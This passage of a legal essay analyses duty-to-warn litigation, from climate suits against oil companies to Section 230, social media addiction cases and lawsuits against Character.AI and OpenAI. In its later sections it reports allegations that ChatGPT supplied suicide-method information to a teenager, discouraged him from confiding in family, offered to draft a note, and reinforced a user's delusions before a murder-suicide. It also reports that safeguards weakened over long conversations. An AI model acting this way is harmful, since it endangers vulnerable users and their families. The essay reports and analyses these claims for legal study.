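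The theory resembles *Cipollone*, where the duty not to deceive survived a federal statute that barred states from requiring extra warnings. Under that theory, a company that had told the truth and sold the same amount of oil would owe Honolulu nothing. The companies, supported by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in the Hawaii case, answer that federal law bars such claims even when they purport to be about advertising. Without the emissions there would be no injury, and a company facing damages in proportion to climate harm would have good reason to sell less fuel.

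Courts have divided over which description to accept.

| Case | Court | What the court thought the case was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *City of New York v. Chevron* | Federal appeals court, 2021 | Global warming, an international problem | Dismissed |
| *Honolulu v. Sunoco* | Hawaii Supreme Court, October 2023 | Deceptive marketing and failure to warn | Goes ahead |
| *Boulder County v. Suncor* | Colorado Supreme Court, May 2025 | Harm in Colorado, as the plaintiffs framed it | Goes ahead, subject to the U.S. Supreme Court |
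| *Baltimore v. BP* | Maryland Supreme Court, March 2026 | Global conduct causing global harm | Dismissed |
| *Leon v. Exxon Mobil* | Washington State trial court, July 2026 | One death in one heatwave | Goes ahead |
| *Multnomah County v. Exxon Mobil* | Oregon trial court, November 2026 | Misrepresentation and failure to warn | Goes ahead |

In Maryland, Baltimore, Annapolis and Anne Arundel County had sued 26 companies. On a motion to dismiss, a court must assume that the facts in the complaint are true, but the Maryland judges held that they need not accept the plaintiffs' account of what kind of claim they are making. They concluded that the local governments wanted to apply Maryland law to pollution from outside the state, which the Clean Air Act does not allow. The judges also rejected every claim under Maryland's own law. According to the law firm Jones Day's *Maryland Supreme Court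 Affirms Dismissal of State Climate Change Suits* (2026), this second ground ends the Maryland cases whatever the U.S. Supreme Court decides about federal law. Maryland Lawyer Blog's *Maryland Supreme Court Shuts Down Local Climate Tort Suits Against Big Oil* reports that Chief Justice Fader agreed with the result but thought the court should have stopped once it found the claims preempted by federal law.

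Judge Adele Ridenour took the opposite view in Oregon on 2 November 2026. Multnomah County, which includes Portland, is seeking nearly $52 billion from oil companies and trade bodies (OPB, *Multnomah County's billion-dollar climate accountability lawsuit a step closer to trial*, 2026). Ridenour accepted that the county's theory of causation involves emissions around the world, but she thought the alleged misrepresentation and failure to warn were what mattered (ruling quoted in Multnomah County's announcement, 2026). She denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss, granting only Valero's, for lack of jurisdiction over the company.

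The claim would really be about deception if a jury made the companies pay only for the warming that their deception added, but the Maryland judges' description would be more accurate if the companies had to pay the whole local cost of climate change. No court has yet had to work out how to separate the two sums, and it is not obvious that anyone can.

### *Suncor v. Boulder County*

The city of Boulder and Boulder County sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, in 2018. In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the Colorado ruling. It had turned down five earlier petitions from fossil fuel companies on the same argument, including one in this case, according to the climate news outlet Drilled.

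Boulder's complaint relies less exclusively on the deception theory than Honolulu's does. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) lists its claims as public and private nuisance, civil conspiracy, unjust enrichment and trespass, with no separate claim for failure to warn. The claims rest partly on misleading advertising and partly on producing and selling the fuel.

At the US Supreme Court hearing on 5 October 2026, Kannon Shanmugam, representing the companies, argued that only federal law can govern pollution that crosses state lines. Otherwise, he said, some 90,000 municipalities could set energy policy by asking juries for catastrophic damages. Kevin Russell, representing Boulder, told the justices, "This case is not about emissions" (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). He also said that people already sue under their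 own state's law over harm that originates in another state, such as a defamatory broadcast from New York or a computer virus from California that damages their property.

Justice Kagan compared the suit to those against tobacco and opioid companies and asked how it differed, though she also suggested at one point that Boulder's theory depended on excessive emissions. Justice Kavanaugh said the county faced a "wall of precedent", according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026). Reporters had different impressions. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) described a majority as doubtful of Boulder's case, while Patteson (2026) led with Justice Barrett calling the companies' arguments "slippery".

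The federal government supports the companies. But in February 2026, as the law firm Jenner & Block notes in *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case*, the EPA withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Its power to regulate those gases depended on that finding. It is harder for the government to argue that the Clean Air Act leaves no room for state law if the Act does not let the EPA regulate these gases. The justices spent little time on this point.

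The Supreme Court may not decide the main question. It can normally review a state case only after a final judgment, and Boulder's case has not gone to trial. Justice Jackson asked why the court should not wait, and Justice Thomas raised the same problem. Justice Alito has withdrawn from the case, so the court could also split four-four, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *Climate Change and State Authority*, expected a decision before July 2027.

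### Juliana Leon

Juliana Leon died of overheating in June 2021, on the hottest day in Washington State's recorded history, when the temperature reached 108°F (42°C). In 2025 her daughter, Misti Leon, sued ExxonMobil, BP, Chevron, Shell and other oil companies for wrongful death. She alleges that they knew for decades what fossil fuels would do to the climate, and that by deceiving the public they delayed action that could have saved her mother. *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'* (Yoder, 2026) reports that about 1,200 people in the region died in the heat that week, and that scientists thought such heat "virtually impossible" without climate change.

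In July 2026 a King County judge refused to dismiss the case. The judge distinguished it from the suits by cities and rejected the companies' claim that the family wanted to regulate global emissions, according to Law360's *Exxon, Chevron Can't Exit Climate Suit Over Wash. Heat Death*. At a hearing in June, the judge had stressed that the case concerned a single death in a "very specific weather event", Law360 reported in *Chevron's Climate Suit Comparison Meets Skeptical Judge*.

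The family has a great advantage over a child who breathed exhaust from leaded petrol, because scientists can say with some confidence that this heatwave would not have happened without climate change. But the family must still link the heat to what the oil companies said, not just to greenhouse gases.

### A duty to warn the human race

The Maryland court held that the companies had no duty to "warn the entire human race of the effects of climate change". In a separate opinion, Justice Gould wrote that no single sale of fuel creates a foreseeable risk to any identifiable person. The danger comes only from everyone's consumption over generations, and he thought tort law was "not up to the task" of dealing with it.

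It is possible to warn everyone. Cigarette makers print a warning on every packet, and Wyeth could have mentioned the risk of polio on posters addressed to a whole town. A maker also doesn't need to know the name of the person it endangers. It seems perverse for a company to owe a duty when it endangers a town but not when it endangers the planet.

Gould's argument is stronger if it concerns the purpose of the warning. Someone who reads a warning about an electric heater can protect herself by hanging the towel somewhere else. A driver who reads about climate change at a petrol pump barely protects himself by driving less, and Juliana Leon would have benefited only if millions of strangers had acted on the warning. A duty not to deceive avoids part of this problem, because a company can obey it by telling the truth when it speaks, however many people are listening, without working out whom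 it ought to contact. Fraud is therefore a more natural claim than failure to warn, although the claimant would usually still have to prove reliance.

The companies can also argue that the danger was public. The climate scientist James Hansen presented his forecasts to Congress in 1988. Supran and his colleagues concluded that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists did. That finding damages Exxon's reputation, but it weakens any claim that Exxon alone had the facts. AI companies that publicise the risks of their own products will have a similar defence.

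Still, a forecast in a scientific volume is not common knowledge, and California's test for strict liability depends on what ordinary consumers would have recognised. The oil companies also face a difficulty that tobacco companies had when they told juries everyone knew smoking caused cancer while still disputing it in public. Exxon would have to explain why Raymond called the science uncertain in 2000 if the risk was by then too well known to need a warning. The claims look strongest for fuel sold in the 1980s and 1990s, when the company had good forecasts that much of the public had not heard of, and weaker for fuel sold later.

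The hardest thing to prove is that honesty would have made a difference. Few drivers in 1985 had a practical alternative to petrol. Better-informed voters might have demanded limits on emissions, but their legislators might have refused, and other countries might have gone on burning coal and oil. Courts are wary of such long chains of causation. *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a court dismissed Michigan's claim that oil companies had raised prices by conspiring to delay the move to clean energy. The court was not convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused the overcharges.

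Multnomah County can also make an argument with a shorter causal chain. It argues that the industry's deception left it unprepared for the heat of 2021, according to the campaign group Center for Climate Integrity's *Oregon county's Big Oil lawsuit moves toward discovery and trial*. On that argument, the county must show that its officials would have prepared for hotter summers if the oil companies had been honest, but not that this honesty would have changed the climate. This is close to an ordinary warning claim. But the county would have to explain why its officials believed the oil industry when they could have read the IPCC's reports, and it could recover only what the lack of preparation cost, which is probably far less than $52 billion.

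## Software, social media and chatbots, 1991 to 2026: does the duty reach code and speech?

Software companies have three defences that a carmaker or an oil company lacks. They can argue that information, not a product, hurt the claimant; that a federal statute protects websites from liability for what other people post; and that the Constitution protects speech. Most of the case law concerns books, websites and social media, and lawyers are now arguing about how much of it applies to chatbots.

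### The mushroom book

In 1988 two enthusiasts ate wild mushrooms they had picked, relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to identify the safe ones. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the book.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia was not strictly liable to two readers who fell ill after relying on it to pick mushrooms. Judge Sneed compared the encyclopedia to a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets, whose paper and print may be a product, though the ideas in it are not. He thought strict liability made sense for goods because the maker can best bear the cost of accidents, but that extending it to ideas might deter people from writing about how to cut trees or keep bees.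 The readers proposed limiting strict liability to books that teach dangerous physical activities, but Sneed did not believe that courts could draw that line.

Their better argument was that courts had already treated air navigation charts as products. Sneed replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use a compass. He added that "Computer software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might belong in the same category as charts and compasses. The case did not involve software, so the remark is not binding, but lawyers have quoted it ever since.

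A chatbot fits on both sides of Sneed's line. Someone who asks one whether a mushroom is safe is using a technical tool, but the answer is a paragraph much like the encyclopedia's. In *Strict Liability for Commercial Intellect*, Mintz calls it artificial to separate the intellectual part of a product, such as a recipe or the software on a disk, from the physical part. The European Union has since included software in its definition of a product by statute.

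The claimants in *Winter* also wanted a warning that the book was incomplete or that Putnam had not checked it. Sneed refused, because a publisher could not know what to warn about without investigating the whole text, and he had just held that it had no duty to investigate. This reasoning is much weaker for an AI developer, which builds the system that writes the answers and usually tests it before release. If those tests turn up dangerous medical advice, the developer already knows what to warn about.

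### Section 230 and other people's words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Congress was reacting partly to a New York decision that had held an internet company liable because it deleted some offensive posts and left others up. Under that decision, a company could lower its risk of liability by not moderating.

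The leading case on warnings concerns Model Mayhem, a networking site for models. Two men, Lavont Flanders and Emerson Callum, found women through the site, lured them and attacked them. According to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage, the site's owner, Internet Brands, had allegedly learned of this from outside sources by 2010 and did not warn its users. A victim who sued as Jane Doe argued that the company had a special relationship with its users that obliged it to warn them.

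The trial court dismissed her case under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit reversed, withdrew its opinion, heard the case again and reached the same result in May 2016, as the digital rights group EFF recounts. The judges reasoned that Doe was not suing Internet Brands as a publisher, because it could have warned its users without removing or editing anything they had posted. Her profile on the site was part of what led to the attack, but the judges held that Section 230 does not bar every claim in which a user's content is a necessary cause of the harm.

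In *Section 230 Baffles 9th Circuit (Again)*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2016) expected every later claimant to find a way to allege failure to warn, which would make companies pay to fight cases that Congress meant to stop. His worry is reasonable, since almost any complaint about harmful content can be rewritten as a complaint about a failure to warn. But in *L.W. v. Snap* (2023), a federal judge in San Diego held that Section 230 barred a failure-to-warn claim over harm from other users' content. Doe's case was stronger because the company had information from outside the site about two specific men. She still had to prove that the company owed her a duty.

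### Whose words are a chatbot's?

Section 230 does not protect a company's own speech, so the dispute over chatbots is about whether their output counts as information from "another" provider. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it.

A developer can argue that its model only rearranges text that other people wrote, in response to a user's prompt. The statute expressly covers companies whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or reorganise it. Courts have also let websites make small edits without losing protection. In 2022 a California appeal court refused to treat the algorithms that select what YouTube carries as Google's own speech.

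The opposing argument is that a chatbot writes sentences nobody else has written. Justice Gorsuch made roughly this point at a 2023 U.S. Supreme Court hearing, suggesting that AI that composes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking and digesting content. A California case about pharmacy software, *Hardin v. PDX* (2014), also helps claimants. The software let a pharmacy shorten the manufacturer's drug warnings, and the short version left out the most serious one. A patient who took the drug went blind. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the software company, because she was suing over the shortening, not the manufacturer's text. A chatbot that summarises a medicine leaflet could leave out the same warning.

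The claimants' reading fits the statute better when the model composes its own answer, while the developer's is more persuasive when the chatbot quotes a web page word for word. The choice between them should matter little if the claim is that the developer hid its own test results, since nobody else supplied those.

### Speech, and warnings as speech

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects speech from government restriction, including through awards of damages. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California court rejected a claim that song lyrics had driven a listener to suicide, because the song was neither directed at causing an imminent suicide nor likely to cause one. But in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest led teenagers to race across the city after a disc jockey, causing a fatal crash. The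 court wrote that the Constitution does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

A chatbot's output is made of words and can discuss any subject a song could, but it is addressed to one person and adjusts to what that person has just said. A developer can also invoke its users' rights, because the First Amendment protects people who receive speech as well as those who produce it.

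A duty to warn raises a different problem, because it makes a company say something. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Zauderer* (1985) that a state may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) it ruled against notices that California required pregnancy centres to display, but said it was not questioning familiar health and safety warnings. A statement of how often a model encouraged self-harm in the developer's tests would probably count as factual. A label calling the chatbot addictive would be easier to challenge, because scientists disagree about whether "addictive" is the right word.

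### Judge Kuhl's ruling of October 2023

All three defences came up when children and their parents sued Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Snap, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and YouTube's owner Google. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies had designed their platforms to be addictive, and that the children had developed depression, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts as a result. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court handled the cases that California had grouped together. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), she decided which of nine claims could go ahead.

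| Claim | Against | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, for design and for failure to warn | All | Dismissed | A social media platform is not a product |
| Product negligence, for design and for failure to warn | All | Dismissed | The same |
| General negligence | All | Survived | Everyone owes ordinary care in managing their property |
| Negligent undertaking, over weak age checks | All | Dismissed | Weak checks left children no worse off than none, and no family alleged relying on them |
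| Fraud | Meta | Survived as concealment only | Meta allegedly hid safety risks; no claimant had seen its false statements |
| Negligent misrepresentation and concealment | Meta | Dismissed | No reliance on a statement; California does not recognise negligent concealment |
| Negligence per se, over children's data | All | Dismissed | The privacy statute rules out such claims |

Kuhl rejected strict liability only partly because apps are intangible. She reasoned that its tests assume a fixed product with a known purpose, such as a lawnmower, which everyone expects to cut grass without injuring anyone. But a grandmother may use Facebook to see her grandchildren and a business may use it to find customers, and the algorithm shows each of them something different. Strict liability also developed to help buyers who had no dealings with the manufacturer and could not show that anyone had been careless.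 These children dealt with the platforms directly, and they alleged that the companies had intended the features that hurt them.

Negligence suited the allegations better because it concerns how a company behaved. California presumes a duty of care, and judges make exceptions only for clear policy reasons. Foreseeability matters most in deciding whether to make an exception, and the complaint was full of the companies' own research. Their knowledge therefore helped to establish both that they owed a duty and that they had breached it.

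The companies objected that the harm came from what other users posted. They have a point, because an endless feed keeps people awake only if it contains posts they want to see. Kuhl relied on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anyone's posts. Kuhl reasoned that the platforms could likewise stop sending notifications at night or remove the endless scroll. She also compared these features to the paper of Sneed's Shakespeare volume rather than to the sonnets, and concluded that the First Amendment did not protect them at this stage.

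Kuhl applied the same distinction to warnings. Meta could have told users what it knew about addiction "without referencing or deleting any content". Such a warning might discourage people from using Instagram, but not because the state disapproved of anything posted there. Kuhl did not decide whether a platform must ever warn about the content itself. A federal court had already dismissed a claim that Netflix should have warned viewers about a series dealing with suicide.

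Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, strongly disagrees with the state judge on Section 230, and with Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge who handled the parallel cases. In November 2023, Gonzalez Rogers examined the platforms feature by feature and let some product claims proceed. Whether a child could use strict liability therefore depended partly on which court had the case.

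The families tried to revive failure to warn as ordinary negligence, without calling the platforms products. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024), Kuhl dismissed that claim too, but only because they had named it without alleging any facts, and she let them try again. She pointed out that the facts would matter. A company that creates a danger generally owes a duty of care, while one that merely fails to protect people from others usually does not.

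### The companies' own research

The complaint quoted a great deal of internal research. Meta had allegedly found that up to 25 per cent of people on Facebook experienced "problematic use", that Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls, and that some teenagers had "an addict's narrative" about using it. In a 2018 Snap study, more than a third of users said it was extremely or very important to keep up a "streak", an unbroken run of exchanges with a friend, and some called the stress of keeping one up intolerable.

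The research is better evidence of what Meta knew than of whether Instagram harmed users. A girl who says in a survey that Instagram makes her feel worse may be right, but her answer can't establish that she would have felt better without it. "Problematic use" also includes experiences much milder than addiction. The research was therefore most useful for the concealment claim, which depended on Meta's knowledge.

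Unlike Florida's Supreme Court in *Prentice*, which required smokers to have relied on a particular statement, Kuhl did not require the plaintiffs to have relied on a particular statement by Meta. One mother had researched Instagram before letting her child join and had come away believing it was safe. She could sue over the research that Meta did not disclose, but not over Mark Zuckerberg's public assurances, because she did not allege that she had heard them.

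### Verdicts and a settlement in 2026

In November 2025 Judge Kuhl refused to end three test cases before trial, according to the law firm Panish's *Judge Rules Social Media Giants Must Face a Jury* (2025). The following March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that had harmed a young user known as K.G.M. Her product liability claims never reached the jury. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* contends that social media will have its "Big Tobacco" moment only if California extends product liability to platforms. The verdict suggests that a claimant with good evidence of the company's conduct can win without that extension. Strict liability would matter more to an injured person who lacks such evidence.

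School districts brought a separate group of cases over the costs of the platforms' effects on pupils. All four companies settled the first case in May 2026, shortly before trial. Claims Journal cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that puts the theoretical maximum liability in the remaining school cases at almost $400 billion, though this is a poor guide to what the companies will pay.

In the largest case, filed in 2023, 29 states accused Meta of breaking children's privacy law, designing features to hook young people, and misleading families about the risks. In June 2026, Meta failed to end the case before trial. In August, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August, and Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at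 Meta, testified in the first week.

Meta settled on 26 August, before any verdict, and agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years. *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (Insurance Journal, 2026) attributes up to $16.7 billion of that to the Oakland case. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026). *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. About $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety measures and together paying the same amount, so the states may never receive it. For comparison, Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion.

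Meta must also set a two-hour daily limit for young users that only a parent can lift, stop notifications during school hours, limit "like" counts and let an independent auditor check its work. These terms change the platforms' design, which protects children who would never read a warning. Béjar objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm and compared the time limit to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day.

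Individuals and school districts kept their right to sue, as individuals had in the tobacco settlement of 1998. Two states, Florida and New Mexico, stayed out. Florida's attorney general thought the terms too lenient, and New Mexico had won its own trial against Meta earlier in the year.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Her claims included failure to warn, under strict liability and negligence.

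In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expression within it. This distinction is close to Sneed's. It works well for a missing age check, which is a defect whatever the characters talk about, but less well for the allegation that the chatbot seemed too human, because a chatbot seems human mainly through what it says.

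Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, because she thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a large language model should count. The company could make the argument again with more evidence. It had not relied on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, so she did not have to decide whether the output was the company's own words or someone else's.

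In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia, before any jury had heard her case or any court had ruled on its merits. The families suing OpenAI can therefore cite Conway's opinion as an argument, but it does not bind other judges.

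## People harmed by their own chatbot use, 2025 and 2026

*Garcia* ended in a settlement, so the main test of what a chatbot's maker must tell its own users is now a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the earliest, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, just over four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

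Their fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers, Edelson PC, wrote later that year. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for schoolwork. The lawyers allege that by March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it and two-thirds of his conversations touched on mental health. They also allege that GPT-4o, the model he used, gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, and offered to help him write a note. No jury has heard these claims. But the lawyers quote at length from the chat logs, and OpenAI relies on the same logs in its defence, so the two sides seem to disagree less about what ChatGPT wrote than about whether it caused his death.

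### What OpenAI allegedly knew

Much of the Raines' evidence about what OpenAI knew comes from documents OpenAI published, and the parties dispute what to infer from them.

| Subject | On the public record | What the Raines allege |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before a Google launch | Chief executive Sam Altman cut months of safety testing to a week and overruled staff who wanted more red-teaming |
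| Rules on suicide, May 2024 | New rules told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI dropped a rule of outright refusal in order to keep people talking |
| Rules on suicide, February 2025 | OpenAI listed self-harm under risky situations, not disallowed content, and still forbade the model to encourage it | OpenAI weakened its safeguards again although its own data showed a growing crisis |
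| Long conversations | In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows | OpenAI had known this for some time and hid it |

The hurried testing is better evidence of what OpenAI should have known than of what it knew. OpenAI's preparedness team later called the process "squeezed", but that team looks for catastrophic risks, so rushing its tests does not show that anyone foresaw a lonely teenager coming to depend on the chatbot. The Raines can still argue from *Borel*, where the court held that a manufacturer must test its product in proportion to the danger.

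Their account of the rule change is questionable. They describe the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote only required the model to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The May 2024 rules also told the model to encourage users to seek support and to give them crisis resources. There is a respectable case for not ending a conversation with someone in distress, who may have nobody else to talk to at that moment. A jury might still ask why ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce song lyrics but not end Adam's conversations. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, it wrote instructions for talking to suicidal users, so it would be hard for the company to argue that it did not expect to have such users.

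In an August 2025 document about its next model, GPT-5, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but scored 73.5 per cent in conversations with several exchanges. Some of that fall may reflect harder questions, but OpenAI confirmed on the day the Raines sued that ChatGPT might point someone to a suicide hotline at first and then break its own rules "after many messages over a long period of time".

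The strength of the Raines' case depends on when OpenAI discovered the problem, but Edelson PC leaves open whether that was before GPT-4o's release or in the months that followed. If OpenAI knew before release, the Raines have a strong claim that it should have warned users from the start. If it learned of the problem after release but before Adam Raine's death in April 2025, they can rely on the duty to warn after a sale. If it learned only after his death, the admission does little to help their case. The lawyers also allege that internal reports showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after May 2024, but they allege this "on information and belief", which means they think it is true and hope to prove it through discovery.

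The Raines also allege that OpenAI's automatic moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but scored the last photograph he sent as no risk. These scores could be evidence that OpenAI had reason to know Adam was in danger, but they are less useful for showing what it knew about the product's effect on other people.

### The warning that was missing

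The Raines say OpenAI should have warned that users could become psychologically dependent on ChatGPT, that its safeguards could fail, and that minors were at particular risk. In their view, a careful company would also have advised people not to replace human relationships with the chatbot and shown parents how to monitor it. They add that OpenAI should have told families and regulators that it had changed its rules on suicide.

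They argue that a warning would have made Adam more sceptical of the chatbot and allowed his parents to supervise or stop his use. The first claim fits badly with the rest of their case. If OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make vulnerable teenagers dependent on it, as they allege, a notice on the screen would probably not have broken that dependency. A warning might have helped in the first weeks, when Adam was asking about geometry and chemistry.

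The argument about Adam's parents is stronger. They can testify about what they would have done, and any parent who learned that a homework tool might discuss suicide methods with their child would have an obvious reason to act. But they must also show that the warning would have reached them. They could not see Adam's conversations, so a warning in the app would have reached only him. An email to a parent, or a rule that a parent must approve the account, would have been much more useful.

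### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). PC Gamer reported that OpenAI also blamed improper and unforeseeable use, cited terms of use that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and denied responsibility because Adam allegedly had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT.

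The terms of use are unlikely to decide the case. Foreseeable misuse is not a complete defence, and OpenAI had already written rules for conversations of this kind. A clause that forbids self-harm is also not a warning, because it does not tell users that the safeguards may fail.

The 100 referrals are a more serious problem for the Raines. A jury might doubt that one more notice would have made a difference to someone who had seen so many. OpenAI also points to messages in which Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, and it may argue that those around him had other signs of danger. The Raines reply that the referrals gave a false impression of safety while the conversation continued. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. Both sides' figures could be accurate. But the claim is that OpenAI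 failed to warn about its product, and a hotline referral addresses the user's own condition instead.

Nobody seriously disputes that Adam was already unwell. His parents quote a message in which he told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They need to prove only that the missing warning was a substantial factor in his death, so his history does not defeat their claim. But it makes the claim harder to prove, because a jury would have to consider whether he would have died anyway, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. His illness may help his parents show that OpenAI had a duty to warn. If OpenAI knew that GPT-4o was dangerous to suicidal teenagers, those teenagers would resemble the few vulnerable users in *Wright v. Carter Products*, the deodorant case.

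### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

California can bring similar lawsuits from different counties before a single judge. Judge Stephen Murphy's *Order Re* (Superior Court of California, 3 February 2026) did this for twelve suits against OpenAI from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda. The suits, which include *Raine* and *Shamblin*, are together named the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Lawyers often call them JCCP 5431, after their Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding number. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the first eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48; the claimants in the other three survived.

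A coordination judge can answer legal questions the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, and can manage discovery once for all of them. The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that the first eight cases involved the same defendants, the same version of ChatGPT and probably the same defences. They pointed out that appeal courts have said very little about chatbots, so separate judges might contradict each other. Each family must still prove causation separately. For example, evidence of what Adam's parents would have done with a warning is useful only in his case, although evidence of what OpenAI knew in May 2024 could be used in every case.

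OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines, who had sued first and had the most to lose from a delay, opposed it. Murphy halted all twelve cases, including any challenge to the complaints, until a coordination judge took over. Soon afterwards, OpenAI said that the claimants' lawyers planned to file more cases.

Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. If Schulman agreed, as Judge Kuhl did for social media, the families could still sue for negligence. Schulman does not appear to have ruled on a demurrer, or on whether OpenAI owed these users a duty to warn.

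Charbel Habib, a civil engineer from Lebanon, is one of the newer claimants. His son Mathias died in April 2026, aged 15. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Mathias as a boy who liked art and photography and had a hard time lying. Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, drew his son into dark ideas about suffering and death, and did not end the conversation when Mathias said he was thinking of suicide. "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it," Habib told reporters. Clarence Borel said much the same about asbestos, but he was speaking of his own choices, while Habib can only infer what his son would have done.

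Mathias died eight months after the Raines sued OpenAI and the company wrote publicly about failures in long conversations. His father will therefore find it much easier than the Raines to prove that OpenAI knew of the risk. OpenAI also has a better argument that it had disclosed the risk, though a post on a company website is a poor way to warn a family in Lebanon who believed their son was "totally safe".

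### The Soelberg cases

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. Both estates sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed Soelberg's delusions that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in the state court in San Francisco, and its case is now part of the coordinated proceeding. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court.

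OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss *Lyons* or put it on hold because a state court was already dealing with the same events. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Federal courts may defer to a parallel state case, but he saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that he relied on differences between the alleged harms, which were violence against another person in one case and a suicide in the other.

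Seeborg decided only which court should hear the case. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT is a product, whether OpenAI owed Soelberg a warning, or whether the complaint states a valid claim. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, accurately lists the ruling as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but readers could easily mistake that for a decision on those questions.

Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as observing that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the defendant knew, or should have known, about the particular risk, and that the risk of Soelberg harming himself may not be the same as the risk of his harming his mother. A developer could have good evidence that its chatbot makes suicidal people worse and none that it makes anyone violent. If courts take this view, an internal test would help only claimants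 whose injuries resemble what it measured. But courts do not always require such a close match, and the judges in the California lead paint case did not.

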